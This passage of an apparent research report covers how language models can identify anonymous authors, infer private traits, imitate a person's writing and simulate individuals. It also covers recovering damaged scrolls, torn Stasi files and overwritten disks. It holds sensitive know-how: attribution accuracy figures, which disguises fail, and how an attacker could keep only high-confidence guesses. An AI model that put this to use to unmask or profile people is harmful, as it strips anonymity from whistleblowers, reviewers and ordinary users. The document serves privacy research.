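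Even with these reservations, practical obscurity no longer protects people who post freely about their work and lives. The models in these tests mostly used clues that a skilled investigator would also have spotted, but they did so at a much lower cost. Lermen and colleagues advise people with pseudonymous accounts to ask whether a team of smart investigators could identify them from their posts. Until recently, most people could answer yes and still feel safe, because no such team would take an interest in them.

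### Counting words

The second route, stylometry, has a longer history. It identifies authors from measurable habits of writing. Its most famous success was with the *Federalist Papers*, the essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under a shared pseudonym in 1787 and 1788 to defend the new American constitution. Hamilton and Madison were later each credited with the same twelve essays. In *Inference and Disputed Authorship* (1964), the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared how often each man used common words that have little to do with the subject, such as "upon", which Hamilton used often and Madison hardly ever. The evidence pointed strongly to Madison for all twelve.

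That was a choice between two men who had left plenty of signed work. *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (Narayanan and colleagues, 2012) tested the same idea on 100,000 bloggers. The software picked the right one about 20% of the time, while a random guess would be right once in 100,000 attempts. But it still needed samples of every candidate's writing. More recent methods do too, including the one in *De-anonymization at scale via tournament-style attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics), which compares candidates against each other in rounds.

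### One text and no list

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a single text and asked who had written it. The model had no web access, no list of candidates and no other writing samples, so it could use only the text and whatever it had retained from its training.

A model might pass such a test by remembering the text along with its author's name. To prevent this, the researchers used texts that had never been public or had appeared only after the models' training data ended. The largest set consisted of 15,136 unpublished, anonymous peer reviews that 3,342 people had written for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Hal Daumé III, one of the researchers, had access to the reviews because he had helped run the conference. He did this part of the work alone, with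 ethical approval, so that his colleagues never saw them.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. The table shows the percentage of texts in each set that each of five models attributed to the right author. For research papers, naming any one author counted as correct, and for Reddit comments the correct answer was the username.

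| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Private reviews by six researchers | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Recent papers on language technology | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
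| Recent stories | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Recent Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Recent public reviews in journals | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |

The ICML result is the most striking because nobody outside the conference could have looked up the answers, and because the reviewers had been told to expect anonymity. Reviewers for such a conference are also unusually easy to identify, since nearly all of them have published papers in the same field and a review shows what its author knows and cares about.

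Someone trying to unmask a reviewer would also have more information than the models had, because ICML had posted a list of its reviewers online. When Daumé gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on that list, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The best possible score with the list was 84%, because some reviewers had asked not to appear on it, so the model named the right person for about nine-tenths of the reviews written by people on the list.

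The Reddit comments came from 860 users. Fable 5.2 named the user behind 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, 13% for those with up to 50 posts, and 2% for those with none. It named the user behind 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology. All the comments were at least 200 words long, and the researchers had chosen forums where people write at length, so the average for Reddit as a whole would be lower. A username isn't a person's name, but an attacker who has one can read everything else posted under it and then look for the owner by the first route.

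### What gives an author away

The models also explained their answers. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a new story in *The New Yorker* to Joyce Carol Oates, citing evidence a stylometrist would recognize: fragmentary sentences with missing subjects, sentences beginning with "For", and menacing speech without quotation marks. For a signed review in *Nature Sustainability*, it combined the reviewer's description of himself as mainly a wellbeing researcher, his view of a specialist dispute about income and happiness, and his British spelling with slightly foreign syntax. The dispute narrowed the candidates to a few specialists, and the language ruled out most of them.

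These explanations may not describe how the model reached its answers, since it can name an author first and find reasons afterwards. Experiments that change what the model sees are better evidence. Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers that seemed to be free of AI writing, gave Opus 5.5 five keywords about each paper's topic, and asked it to name two researchers who worked on that problem. For 12% of the papers, at least one of the two was an author. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When the model had the full text and was asked to name an author, it succeeded for 76%. Knowing who works on what accounts for much of the model's success, but not all of it. The rest isn't necessarily style, because a full paper also contains methods, examples and arguments that the abstract leaves out.

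Some authors are easier to identify because they cite their own work. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of the public reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the others. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation, so self-citation explains a small part of the results.

The model did better with longer texts, identifying the writer of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, although each group had only about 30 stories.

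Fable 5.2's stated confidence was also good at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, even though it was too low overall. On the public texts, its average stated confidence was 17%, and 27% of its answers were correct. When it stated a confidence of 25% or more, which it did for a quarter of the texts, it was right 87% of the time. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong names given with at least 80% confidence, compared with 3.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1% for DeepSeek. Overall accuracy therefore understates the danger to the people it can identify, because an attacker can discard the low-confidence guesses and keep the rest. An attacker using DeepSeek, which was the most confident model and performed worst, would wrongly accuse many people.

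### Familiar and unfamiliar writers

A model's success depends most on how familiar it already is with the author. Desai and colleagues asked each model to rate its familiarity with a person from 0 to 3, given only a name or username. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. Opus 5.5 identified 92% of the recent stories by authors it rated as very familiar, and none of the 91 by authors it rated as unfamiliar.

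This question predicted success better than more obvious measures of fame. ICML reviewers' publication and citation counts were only weakly related to how often Fable 5.2 recognized their reviews. On Reddit, in a random pair of accounts where Opus 5.5 identified only one, the identified account has the higher familiarity rating 89% of the time. Choosing between them by number of recent posts is right 78% of the time. Developers don't publish their training data, so for now this question may be the best way for people to find out how exposed they are, although a low rating from today's model doesn't guarantee that the next one won't identify them.

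Giving a model more time to reason helps most with people who are only slightly familiar to it. The researchers ran 442 Reddit comments at several levels of reasoning effort. For accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest. This group was small, and among the 19 accounts that could be compared directly at both settings, accuracy rose from 8% to 44%. For very familiar accounts, extra effort made almost no difference because the model already identified nearly 90% of their comments. For unfamiliar accounts, accuracy was zero until the highest setting, where it reached 8%.

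A plausible explanation is that the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, contain faint information about many people, and that reasoning makes more of it usable. Studies of factual questions have likewise found that reasoning improves models' recall of rare facts more than of common ones. The explanation would also account for how a model could identify a few users despite answering that it didn't know them. Its weights may contain information about what they write that is only weakly linked to their usernames.

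The same knowledge can be used for forgery. Given only a username and a forum, Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in that user's style. It then read the comments without being told whom they imitated. For 74 of the 166 accounts that it both knew and could recognize from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the intended user. It never did so for accounts it neither knew nor could recognize. Attributing a new text to someone may therefore show only that somebody asked a machine to write like that person, although this test doesn't show that the imitations would fool a friend of the user.

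### Disguising a text

In mid-2026 Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said he had published a document about Ethereum under another name at some point this decade, and challenged people to find it. He guessed that between 200 and 2,000 Ethereum documents were at least as important as his, and said he had no idea how hard the search would be.

Somebody used an AI to find a text that Buterin had disguised in 2024. Buterin wrote that the AI had bypassed his disguise "completely". He explained that he had written the text in Chinese, translated it into English with a language model running on his own computer, and corrected the translation by hand. This did not hide his intellectual habits or his way of explaining mathematics and algorithms, which the AI recognized.

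This is good evidence that disguising only the prose can fail, but it was quite an easy test of ordinary anonymity. The searchers knew who the author was and that the document existed, and finding one document among 2,000 takes about 11 bits of information, compared with 33 to find one person in the world. Buterin has also published a lot on the same subject under his own name. And he was available to confirm the right answer, whereas someone looking for a real whistleblower might have several plausible candidates and no one to confirm which is correct.

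Older stylometry was easier to defeat. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, asked people to hide their style as they wrote, and found that this made the methods of the time no more accurate than guessing. Running a text through machine translation did little to disguise it. Those methods relied mainly on features of the language, so people could evade them by deliberately changing how they wrote. Hiding how one thinks is harder, especially in a technical document, which is usually published to share that thinking.

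Desai and colleagues tested disguise on a larger scale by having Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make the author's style less recognizable while keeping the content the same. For the private reviews by six researchers, the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and Argon fell from about 41% to 15%. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 17% to 10%. For papers, accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%. Rewriting also did little to hide the fiction writers Opus 5.5 knew very well. It identified who wrote 32 of their 34 stories before rewriting and, on average, between 27 and 28 afterward. The researchers didn't report how Fable 5.2, the strongest model, did on the rewritten texts.

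Having an AI write the whole text seems to hide the author more. A detection program classified 770 of the 1,559 public reviews as AI-generated, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for only 3.5% of these, compared with 39% of the others. Some of that gap could have other causes, since the researchers had asked the models for a human author and prominent reviewers may be less likely to have an AI write their reviews. Still, if the AI supplies the ideas as well as the words, the text may contain very little information about the person behind it.

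Other defences have to come from companies. Websites can limit how much data anyone downloads at once and try to detect automated collection. These measures make searches of a whole platform more expensive, but they don't affect copies that people already have. AI developers can train models to refuse, but in these tests even the two Claude models, which refused most often, did so for fewer than 2% of the texts. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting large-scale attacks, because summarizing a profile or ranking a list looks like ordinary work. Deleting old posts may keep them out of future training data, but it doesn't remove what existing models have learned from them.

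### Which limits would a stronger model remove?

Better models pose the greatest risk to people about whom today's models have learned a little. The relevant information is evidently there, since models already recover some of it when they reason more. Models have also improved quickly. Fable 5.2 recognized nearly twice as many Reddit comments as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. Rewriting a text is likely to give people with distinctive ideas less protection as models improve, because it removes the clues that are easiest for a model to find and leaves others that a better model could learn to use.

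Better reasoning can't help when there is nothing to connect the text to. Someone who opens a new account, posts forty words about a delayed train and never returns may have written something that thousands of passengers could have written. Even a superhuman AI with only that text would have to guess among them. The same is probably true of many of the film fans with one film in common, if the attacker has only their opinions about films. But Lermen and colleagues had deliberately discarded everything else those people had posted, which a real attacker would keep.

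The failures on unknown writers are harder to interpret, because "unknown" only means unknown to the model. Somebody who has never published a story may have sent thousands of emails from a work account. An employer trying to identify who leaked a memo has those emails and a list of the staff, and in the ICML test a list of names alone raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. If an unknown writer has a LinkedIn page, a few facts in the text could be enough to identify them, however ordinary the prose. For these people, the main obstacle is access to the right data. A more intelligent system would make better use of the emails if it had them, but it couldn't work out from a leaked memo alone what an unknown employee's other writing was like.

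More writers may let AI write their prose and do some of their thinking, which could make them harder to identify. Unsigned texts from before about 2023 don't have that protection. People almost always wrote them without AI, often at length and over many years, and can't disguise them now.

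## How much can be inferred about a person's character and private life?

Someone who unmasks an anonymous account usually wants to know more than a name. They may want to know whether the owner is ill, how they vote, or whether they would take a bribe. People rarely write such things down, but their records often contain weak clues to them. Privacy researchers use the term "attribute inference" for working out unstated facts about a person from these clues.

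### Facts that people never stated

In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel studied the Facebook Likes of 58,000 volunteers, which showed what bands, brands and jokes they had publicly approved of. Given the Likes of one gay man and one straight man, their statistical model could tell which was which 88% of the time, although fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay group. It worked by adding up tastes that individually revealed very little. (As in the experiment with dating photographs, the even split makes the task easier than picking out gay men in a whole population.)

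That model had to learn from thousands of people whose answers the researchers already knew, but language models can do without such examples. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 Reddit users' comments, and its first guess at facts such as their city, income and education was right about 85% of the time. In one example, the writer complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual traffic manoeuvre that points to Melbourne.

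A small share of a person's comments can be enough to infer their age or sex. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a system on 208 real Reddit users, after removing comments that directly stated their age or sex. The system got age right for 81% of them and sex for 88%, and typically cited about 3% of a user's comments as evidence. Those comments alone were enough for a correct answer 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of comments chosen at random.

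*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) examined the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers removed messages in which people described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked a language model to guess personal details, including nationality, from the rest. The model correctly identified the nationality of 95% of the Indians and 81% of the Brazilians, but only 53% of the Pakistanis. Many of the Brazilians were identifiable because they wrote in Portuguese. These results may overstate how much cleaned text reveals about nationality, because the detailed description of the method suggests that place names were not removed.

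The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, often because they had asked about software or finance, and it put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. Newer models make similar mistakes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that six frontier models misjudged writers' ages when the writing defied expectations. Such guesses take away the privacy of people who resemble their group, but they may also create false profiles of unusual people, and an investigator who trusts those profiles will get these people wrong.

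Some of the more sensitive facts are harder to infer than others. Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian participants, and scored the guesses from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Guesses about religion reached 0.83 using YouTube searches, but the best score was 0.62 for income and 0.52 for voting preference. A general political leaning may be easier to infer than a vote. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that models could infer political leaning reliably even from discussions that weren't about politics, and did better when they pooled many texts by the same person.

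*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) used 240 synthetic conversations. When the model guessed about someone's mental health, its first answer was right 75% of the time, and one of its first three was right 95% of the time. Real conversations may be harder because people disclose different things in them. But Khan and colleagues and Zaman and Garimella used models from 2024, and the best current models would probably do better.

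### Simulating a particular person

A list of attributes leaves out much of a person's character. A more ambitious test is whether an AI can answer new questions as a particular person would.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had 1,052 American adults talk to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their childhoods, families, work and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. They repeated all three two weeks later. In the current version of the study, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 information about each participant and told it to imitate that person. They left out survey questions that the interview had largely covered.

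The table shows how often each method matched a person's original answers to 150 survey questions. The last column is that figure divided by 79.5%, the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later.

| Method | Answers matched (%) | Relative to people's own consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0 | 44 |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3 | 75 |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4 | 76 |
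| Simulation from interview | 69.4 | 87 |
| Simulation from interview and other survey answers | 72.8 | 92 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5 | 100 |

The study's first version, which used an older model, became known for reporting a relative accuracy of 85%. Giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75% without any information about the individual, so such figures are less impressive than they sound. From that baseline, the interview took the simulation half of the way to people's own consistency, and adding survey answers took it two-thirds of the way.

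This is still a substantial gain, and it came mainly from what people said rather than how they said it. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when the researchers reduced the interviews to bullet points, and by just over two points when they randomly deleted 80% of each transcript. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

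The simulations did worse at predicting what people would do. In the economic games, where players decided how to treat others with money at stake, simulations given both the interview and survey answers were slightly less accurate than predicting the average choice every time. People's accounts of themselves may not reveal much about how they behave in such situations. A diary might have the same weakness, but a bank statement might not, because it records what a person did.

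### Knowing the person or only the group

Predictions of individuals have been much weaker in other studies. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins", language-model simulations of real people, from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They compared 1,784 people with their twins in 19 new studies, on 164 outcomes such as attitudes to hiring by algorithm. The twins were 75% accurate on average, meaning that their answers were typically off by a quarter of the scale. But simulations given only demographic information were just as accurate, and simulations given no information about the person reached 73%.

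Peng and colleagues also measured the correlation between predicted and actual answers, which shows whether the people predicted to give higher answers really did. The average was only 0.20, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Accuracy and correlation can differ. Suppose, for example, that three people rate how much they like three things, from 0 to 10.

| | Music | Their job | Eating insects |
|---|---|---|---|
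| Fay | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Gus | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Hal | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Average | 9 | 6 | 2 |

A simulation that gave everyone the average ratings would be off by two-thirds of a point on average, which makes it 93% accurate. Its ratings would also correlate above 0.97 with each person's own ratings across the three questions, because all three people prefer music to insects. But it couldn't show that Fay likes music more than Hal does. To test for that, researchers have to compare people on one question at a time, and on that measure this simulation has no predictive value. A simulation that predicted 8, 7 and 6 for music would be two points off every time but would rank the three people correctly.

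Peng and colleagues compared people on each question, whereas Park and colleagues had reported correlations across questions for each person, which are usually much higher. In Park and colleagues' personality results, for example, simulations from demographics alone had a correlation of 0.73 with people's real scores, yet their average error was no smaller than if they had given everyone the average score. Most of that correlation presumably reflects what people have in common. Adding the interview and survey answers reduced the error from 0.65 to 0.47 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 when people retook the test.

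Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, looked only at how individuals differed from the average answer to each question. In all four datasets, predicting the average for everyone was more accurate than using the language model. In one dataset, people had answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation in their differences from the average was stable between the two occasions, and the language model accounted for about 5%.

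Of the 61 percentage points that were stable, only 6 came from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people. The other 55 came from responses to particular questions, such as enjoying jazz but disliking cilantro, which a general description of someone's personality may not reveal. The model recovered about a tenth of these 55 points, almost entirely on questions about support for government policies, where other facts about a person are more informative.

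Park and colleagues asked people about their lives and opinions, then predicted their answers to a survey on the same subjects. Peng and colleagues often asked about things that had little to do with the information the twins were given. This difference probably explains some of the remaining gap between the two sets of results. The newer model may also have helped. Given interviews and survey answers, Opus 5.5 matched the real person more often than it matched a simulation of nobody in particular, while the earlier twins were closer to that kind of simulation.

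A stronger AI could probably infer more from the same records. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to them, trained on other participants' answers to each question. It accounted for 15% of the variation, nearly three times as much as the language model did, but only a quarter of the stable part. A better method might recover more, though some of the rest is probably missing from the records altogether.

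### The limit set by inconsistency

If a person answers the same question differently a month apart, a prediction based only on their lasting character must be wrong at least once. Researchers therefore compare the accuracy of simulations with how consistently people repeat their own answers, though this consistency isn't a strict upper limit on accuracy.

Suppose someone is undecided about a question and answers yes at random 70% of the time. Two of their answers will match only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a simulation that always predicts yes will be right 70% of the time. So a very good simulation could match people's answers more often than people repeat them, and a future system might beat the 79.5% in Park and colleagues' study.

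Some of the 39% that Ahn and colleagues count as noise may be predictable. They assume that it is unrelated to anything a simulation could use, which is reasonable for a simulation built from old survey answers. But someone might have given a gloomier answer after a sleepless night, and their watch may have recorded how little they slept. An AI with a detailed record of that day could predict some of the variation that would look random to an AI with only a record of the person's character.

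Other facts depend on more than one person. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) summarizes research on speed dating in which the largest share of the variation in how much people desired each other was specific to the pair. What people had reported about themselves beforehand couldn't predict that share.

### Restoring a mind from records

Some people hope that records could preserve a whole mind. *Lifelogging as life extension*, a page on LessWrong, a forum popular with people interested in AI, describes the practice of recording a life so that someone can reconstruct the person's identity after death. Matthew Barnett's *The case for lifelogging as life extension* (2020) begins by comparing lifelogging with cryonics, in which people arrange to be frozen at death in the hope of preserving the information in their brains.

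In *Sideloading*, Turchin and Sitelew (2024) propose giving a language model a book-length list of facts about a living person, starting with the most predictive, and then correcting the result with that person's feedback. They argue that a finite list is enough to model the person with high fidelity. One reason to take this seriously is that human minds have a lot in common, so an AI that understood people well would need the records only for what makes this person different.

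Attempts so far are crude. *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* (2026) describes a model of a Moscow transhumanist who died suddenly in 2022 and so can't correct it. The model's maker acknowledges that a lot of data is missing and that it often forgets things and keeps going back to Kiriluk's unfinished PhD.

AI can fairly easily imitate a person well enough to convince strangers. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, trained a small language model on ten years of a volunteer's private messages. Five strangers often found its imitations more plausible than the volunteer's real replies, but seven friends picked the real replies most often. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system from ten years of one researcher's messages and let his friends and colleagues chat with it. In 7 of 10 rounds they chose the system over a friend impersonating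 him, and in 13 of 20 they chose the real man over the system. Both results could easily be due to chance, and the participants spent ten minutes discussing how to get a baby elephant off a skyscraper, which tests only a small part of how a person thinks.

Different minds can produce the same behaviour. Two people may turn down every invitation, one because he is shy and the other because parties bore him. More records will help if the two ever behave differently and a trace of the difference survives. Otherwise, even a superhuman AI could not tell which of them it was reconstructing.

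Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, avoids this problem by judging a clone only by whether observers can tell it from the original. He argues that the clone should match the range of ways the person might have responded, rather than the exact course their life would have taken. That standard is sensible for a clone that has to deal with new situations, but it is less useful to a historian, who wants to know which of those responses actually happened.

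The results from Ahn and colleagues are also evidence against the idea that a short list of the most important facts would be enough to model a person. If most of what is distinctive about people is specific to particular questions, a faithful model needs a record that covers a great many of them. Ten years of messages might do that for some people, but people write messages with a reader in mind. Peng and colleagues found that their digital twins did worse on questions where people tend to give the answer that makes them look good. Search histories are probably less affected by how people want to appear.

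Records preserve lasting dispositions best, because many weak traces of the same disposition add up, as they did with the hundred clerks. If each of 100 independent traces had only a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer about whether somebody was generous, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. Losing some of the traces would make little difference, which may be why the simulations still did well with a fifth of each interview.

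A passing thought may leave no traces outside the brain. Suppose a man at a bus stop in 2019 wondered for a few seconds whether to leave his wife, decided not to, and never mentioned it. If he had the same thought for years, his searches, messages or spending might reveal it. But if he had it only once and it changed nothing he did, the only traces were probably in his brain, and they are unlikely to outlast it in any readable form. An AI that read the couple's messages might guess that he had considered leaving at some point, but it could not infer from them what he thought in those few seconds.

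## What can be recovered from damaged records, photographs and DNA?

A stronger AI could restore some records that people have torn up, erased or blurred, or that fires and floods have damaged. It is hard to tell which ones from how bad the damage looks. A scroll that looks like a lump of charcoal may still contain most of its text, while shrinking a photograph can permanently remove a face.

### Reading scrolls without opening them

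The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 carbonized a library of papyrus scrolls in a villa at Herculaneum. Since excavators found the scrolls in the eighteenth century, people have damaged many by trying to unroll them. Hundreds are still sealed. *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus* (Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues, June 2026) reports that researchers read everything that survives of one sealed scroll, PHerc. 1667, without opening it.

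They first scanned it at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. A computer combined views from many angles into a three-dimensional image made of cubes 2.4 thousandths of a millimetre wide.

The next step, virtual unwrapping, finds the rolled sheet within that image. A neural network marks the cubes that probably lie on the papyrus surface, and software builds a mesh along them. Where the eruption crushed layers together, the mesh can jump from one layer to the next and join unrelated lines of text, so people check it against the scan and correct it. The software then flattens the mesh into a page.

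The writing is still hard to see because the ink and the charred papyrus are both mostly carbon and absorb X-rays almost equally. But ink can leave a faint texture, a slight relief or a trace of metal. The researchers trained a network to recognize these signs using fragments of other scrolls on which the writing is exposed and visible in infrared photographs. They matched the photographs to scans of the same fragments, and the network learned to predict the ink from the scans alone. At first it found only traces of writing in the sealed scroll. The researchers added its most credible predictions to the training examples and repeated the process, and more text appeared each time.

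Training a network on its own predictions could teach it to draw letters that aren't there. Angelotti and colleagues therefore showed it only squares about 0.6 millimetres wide and never trained it on letters or words, so it had little opportunity to complete a word just because it would make sense. Nine papyrologists transcribed the result and marked the doubtful letters.

Another scroll, PHerc. Paris. 4, provided a stronger check. In 2023, contestants in the Vesuvius Challenge, an open competition to read the scrolls, used a similar network to read several columns from a coarser scan. The new scan is sharp enough to show the ink directly, and *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time* (Vesuvius Challenge, 2026) reports that this ink matches the 2023 text "one-to-one". The earlier network had therefore found real ink. This is good evidence for the method, but less direct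 evidence for PHerc. 1667, where the ink is much harder to see.

The scroll PHerc. 1667 seems to contain a Stoic treatise on ethics. Only the lower parts of 22 columns survive, because earlier attempts to open the scroll destroyed its outer layers, and no analysis of the scan can recover them. About 4% of the surviving surface has traces of ink that nobody can yet decipher.

Researchers have recovered much longer stretches of two other scrolls. Vesuvius Challenge's *A New $1M Grand Prize for 2027* reports about 140 unwrapped columns from PHerc. Paris. 4, and the University of Kentucky reports more than 70 from PHerc. 172, a scroll in Oxford. Angelotti and colleagues estimate that the 179 best-preserved sealed scrolls contain between 21,000 and 36,000 columns. The columns recovered so far would be about 1% of that.

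A reading from November 2026 shows how knowledge of a language can both help and mislead. In *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years*, Henderson and Nicolardi (2026) describe how several teams found the same eight Greek letters in a scroll that nobody had read before. The traces that followed looked like either a *mu* or a *nu*. Then one team's slightly clearer image showed a diagonal stroke, and the papyrologists agreed that the traces were two letters, *alpha* and *iota*. This made it very plausible that the text was a known philosophical phrase meaning "that which is in itself desirable". A language model might have suggested the phrase before anyone could see the stroke, but even a correct guess wouldn't have been a reading of the scroll.

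The remaining work is slow because people have to correct the meshes. The Vesuvius Challenge has offered a million dollars for reading another complete scroll with at most eight hours of human input. AI agents already do some of the research. Vesuvius Challenge's *We are cooking* reports that one agent almost doubled a measure of how well a network trained on one scroll detects ink in another.

A superhuman AI could probably get much more from the existing scans of the Herculaneum scrolls, but the scans lack some of the detail needed to read the text. When Angelotti and colleagues scanned part of PHerc. 1667 at about twice the resolution, they could read passages that had been illegible. The scrolls will need to stay intact until someone scans them well enough to read.

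### The torn Stasi files

In the autumn of 1989, as the East German regime collapsed, officers of its secret police, the Stasi, began destroying their files. They burned and pulped some, but there was too much paper for the shredders, so they tore up a lot of it by hand and put it in bags. Citizens who occupied the Stasi's offices stopped the destruction. About 16,000 bags survived, and the Stasi Records Archive's *The reconstruction of torn documents* estimates that they hold 400 to 600 million fragments of 40 to 55 million pages. Fraunhofer magazine's *The Stasi puzzle* (2008) reported that 30 people would need 600 to 800 years to put the fragments together by hand.

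In 2007 the Fraunhofer Institute for Production Systems and Design Technology, in Berlin, began a pilot project to reassemble torn documents by computer. A scanner records both sides of each fragment. The software sorts the fragments by features such as colour, texture and shape, then compares the outlines of those that might belong together. When two fit, it treats them as one larger piece and searches again.

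The sorting is essential because 500 million fragments make about 125 quadrillion possible pairs. Each bag in the pilot held about 30,000 fragments, which make about 450 million pairs, so the task is far easier if the fragments of a page are usually in the same bag.

According to Fraunhofer IPK (2023), the software reassembled more than 700,000 fragments into 91,000 pages, including some that had been in over 100 pieces. People working by hand usually attempt pages in no more than six to eight pieces. But the 91,000 pages came from only 23 bags. By January 2026, people had restored about 1.74 million sheets from around 600 bags by hand, according to the German government's report to parliament, *Evaluierungsbericht zum Transformationsprozess des Stasi-Unterlagen-Archivs in das Bundesarchiv* (Bundesregierung, 2026).

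The government and the archive disagree with Fraunhofer IPK about why the automated project stalled. According to the government's report, the scanners couldn't handle the volume and the software left too much for people to correct. The archive adds that the project never reached its target of 80% automation. Fraunhofer IPK replies that the software had been shown to work, and that the project stopped because parliament approved only two million of the six million euros needed for a proper scanning line.

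Either way, scanning was a large part of the problem. The government ended the contract in 2023 and looked for other suppliers, but none had a system that already did a comparable job. It estimates that the whole task could cost tens to hundreds of millions of euros, and it has budgeted no money even for a new pilot. According to MOZ's *Stasi-Unterlagen* (2026), a German newspaper report from September, electronic reconstruction was still making no progress.

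The files are a clear example of scattered information. A stronger AI would probably match the fragments with little human help, but a person or robot would first have to take hundreds of millions of scraps out of the bags, flatten them and scan them.

A few thousand other bags contained machine-shredded paper, which the archive inspected and had destroyed in 1991. By 2008, Fraunhofer's researchers had reconstructed a bag of machine-shredded documents for a tax office, so some of the archive's shredded paper might have been recoverable too.

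### Deleted and overwritten data

When someone deletes a file from a hard disk, the computer usually just removes the file from its index and marks the space as free. The contents stay there until new data overwrite them. In 2003 the computer scientists Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat published a study of second-hand disks they had bought. Previous owners had properly wiped only 12 of the 129 working disks, and the researchers found thousands of credit card numbers on the rest.

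Overwriting, by contrast, replaces the magnetic pattern that held the data. In 1996 the computer scientist Peter Gutmann warned that even this might leave a trace. He explained that writing a 1 over a 0 produces a signal of about 0.95, while writing a 1 over a 1 produces about 1.05. A disk drive reads both as 1, but a much more sensitive instrument might tell them apart. He described a sequence of 35 overwrites to prevent such recovery, and many people adopted it as a rule.

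NBER's *Can Intelligence Agencies Read Overwritten Data?* points out that none of Gutmann's references describes anyone recovering sensitive information that had been overwritten. The references report experiments that found some evidence of earlier values in individual bits. NBER also argues that overwriting with random data would make recovery impossible, because an investigator has to know what the new data were. That reason doesn't hold after a single pass, because the investigator can read the new data from the disk.

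In 2008, Craig Wright, Dave Kleiman and Shyaam Sundhar tested whether overwritten data could be recovered from real disks. On a used disk, they could recover a bit's previous value 56% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. At that rate, the chance of getting all eight bits of one letter right is under 1%. They concluded that overwritten data are practically unrecoverable. In SANS's *Overwriting Hard Drive Data* (2009), Wright noted that the American standards agency NIST also considers overwriting once to be enough.

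That calculation assumes every letter is unpredictable, but English letters can be partly predicted from the surrounding text. A very good reader therefore needs only about one bit of information per letter to restore ordinary English. Readings that are right 56% of the time supply only about 0.08 bits per letter, so even a superhuman AI would have less than a tenth of the information it needed.

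Wright and his co-authors read 92% of the bits correctly on an unused disk of an older type. Readings that accurate carry nearly five bits of information about each letter, so a language model could in theory use them to restore plain text. Their conclusion therefore depends on how noisy real disks are as well as on how quickly small errors multiply.

Checking for a known file would be easier than reading an unknown one. Suppose an investigator has a copy of a file a million bits long and wants to know whether it was once on the disk. If it was, and if the 56% rate held throughout and the errors were independent, about 560,000 of the readings would match the copy. An unrelated file would match about 500,000, give or take a thousand, so the investigator could easily tell the two cases apart.

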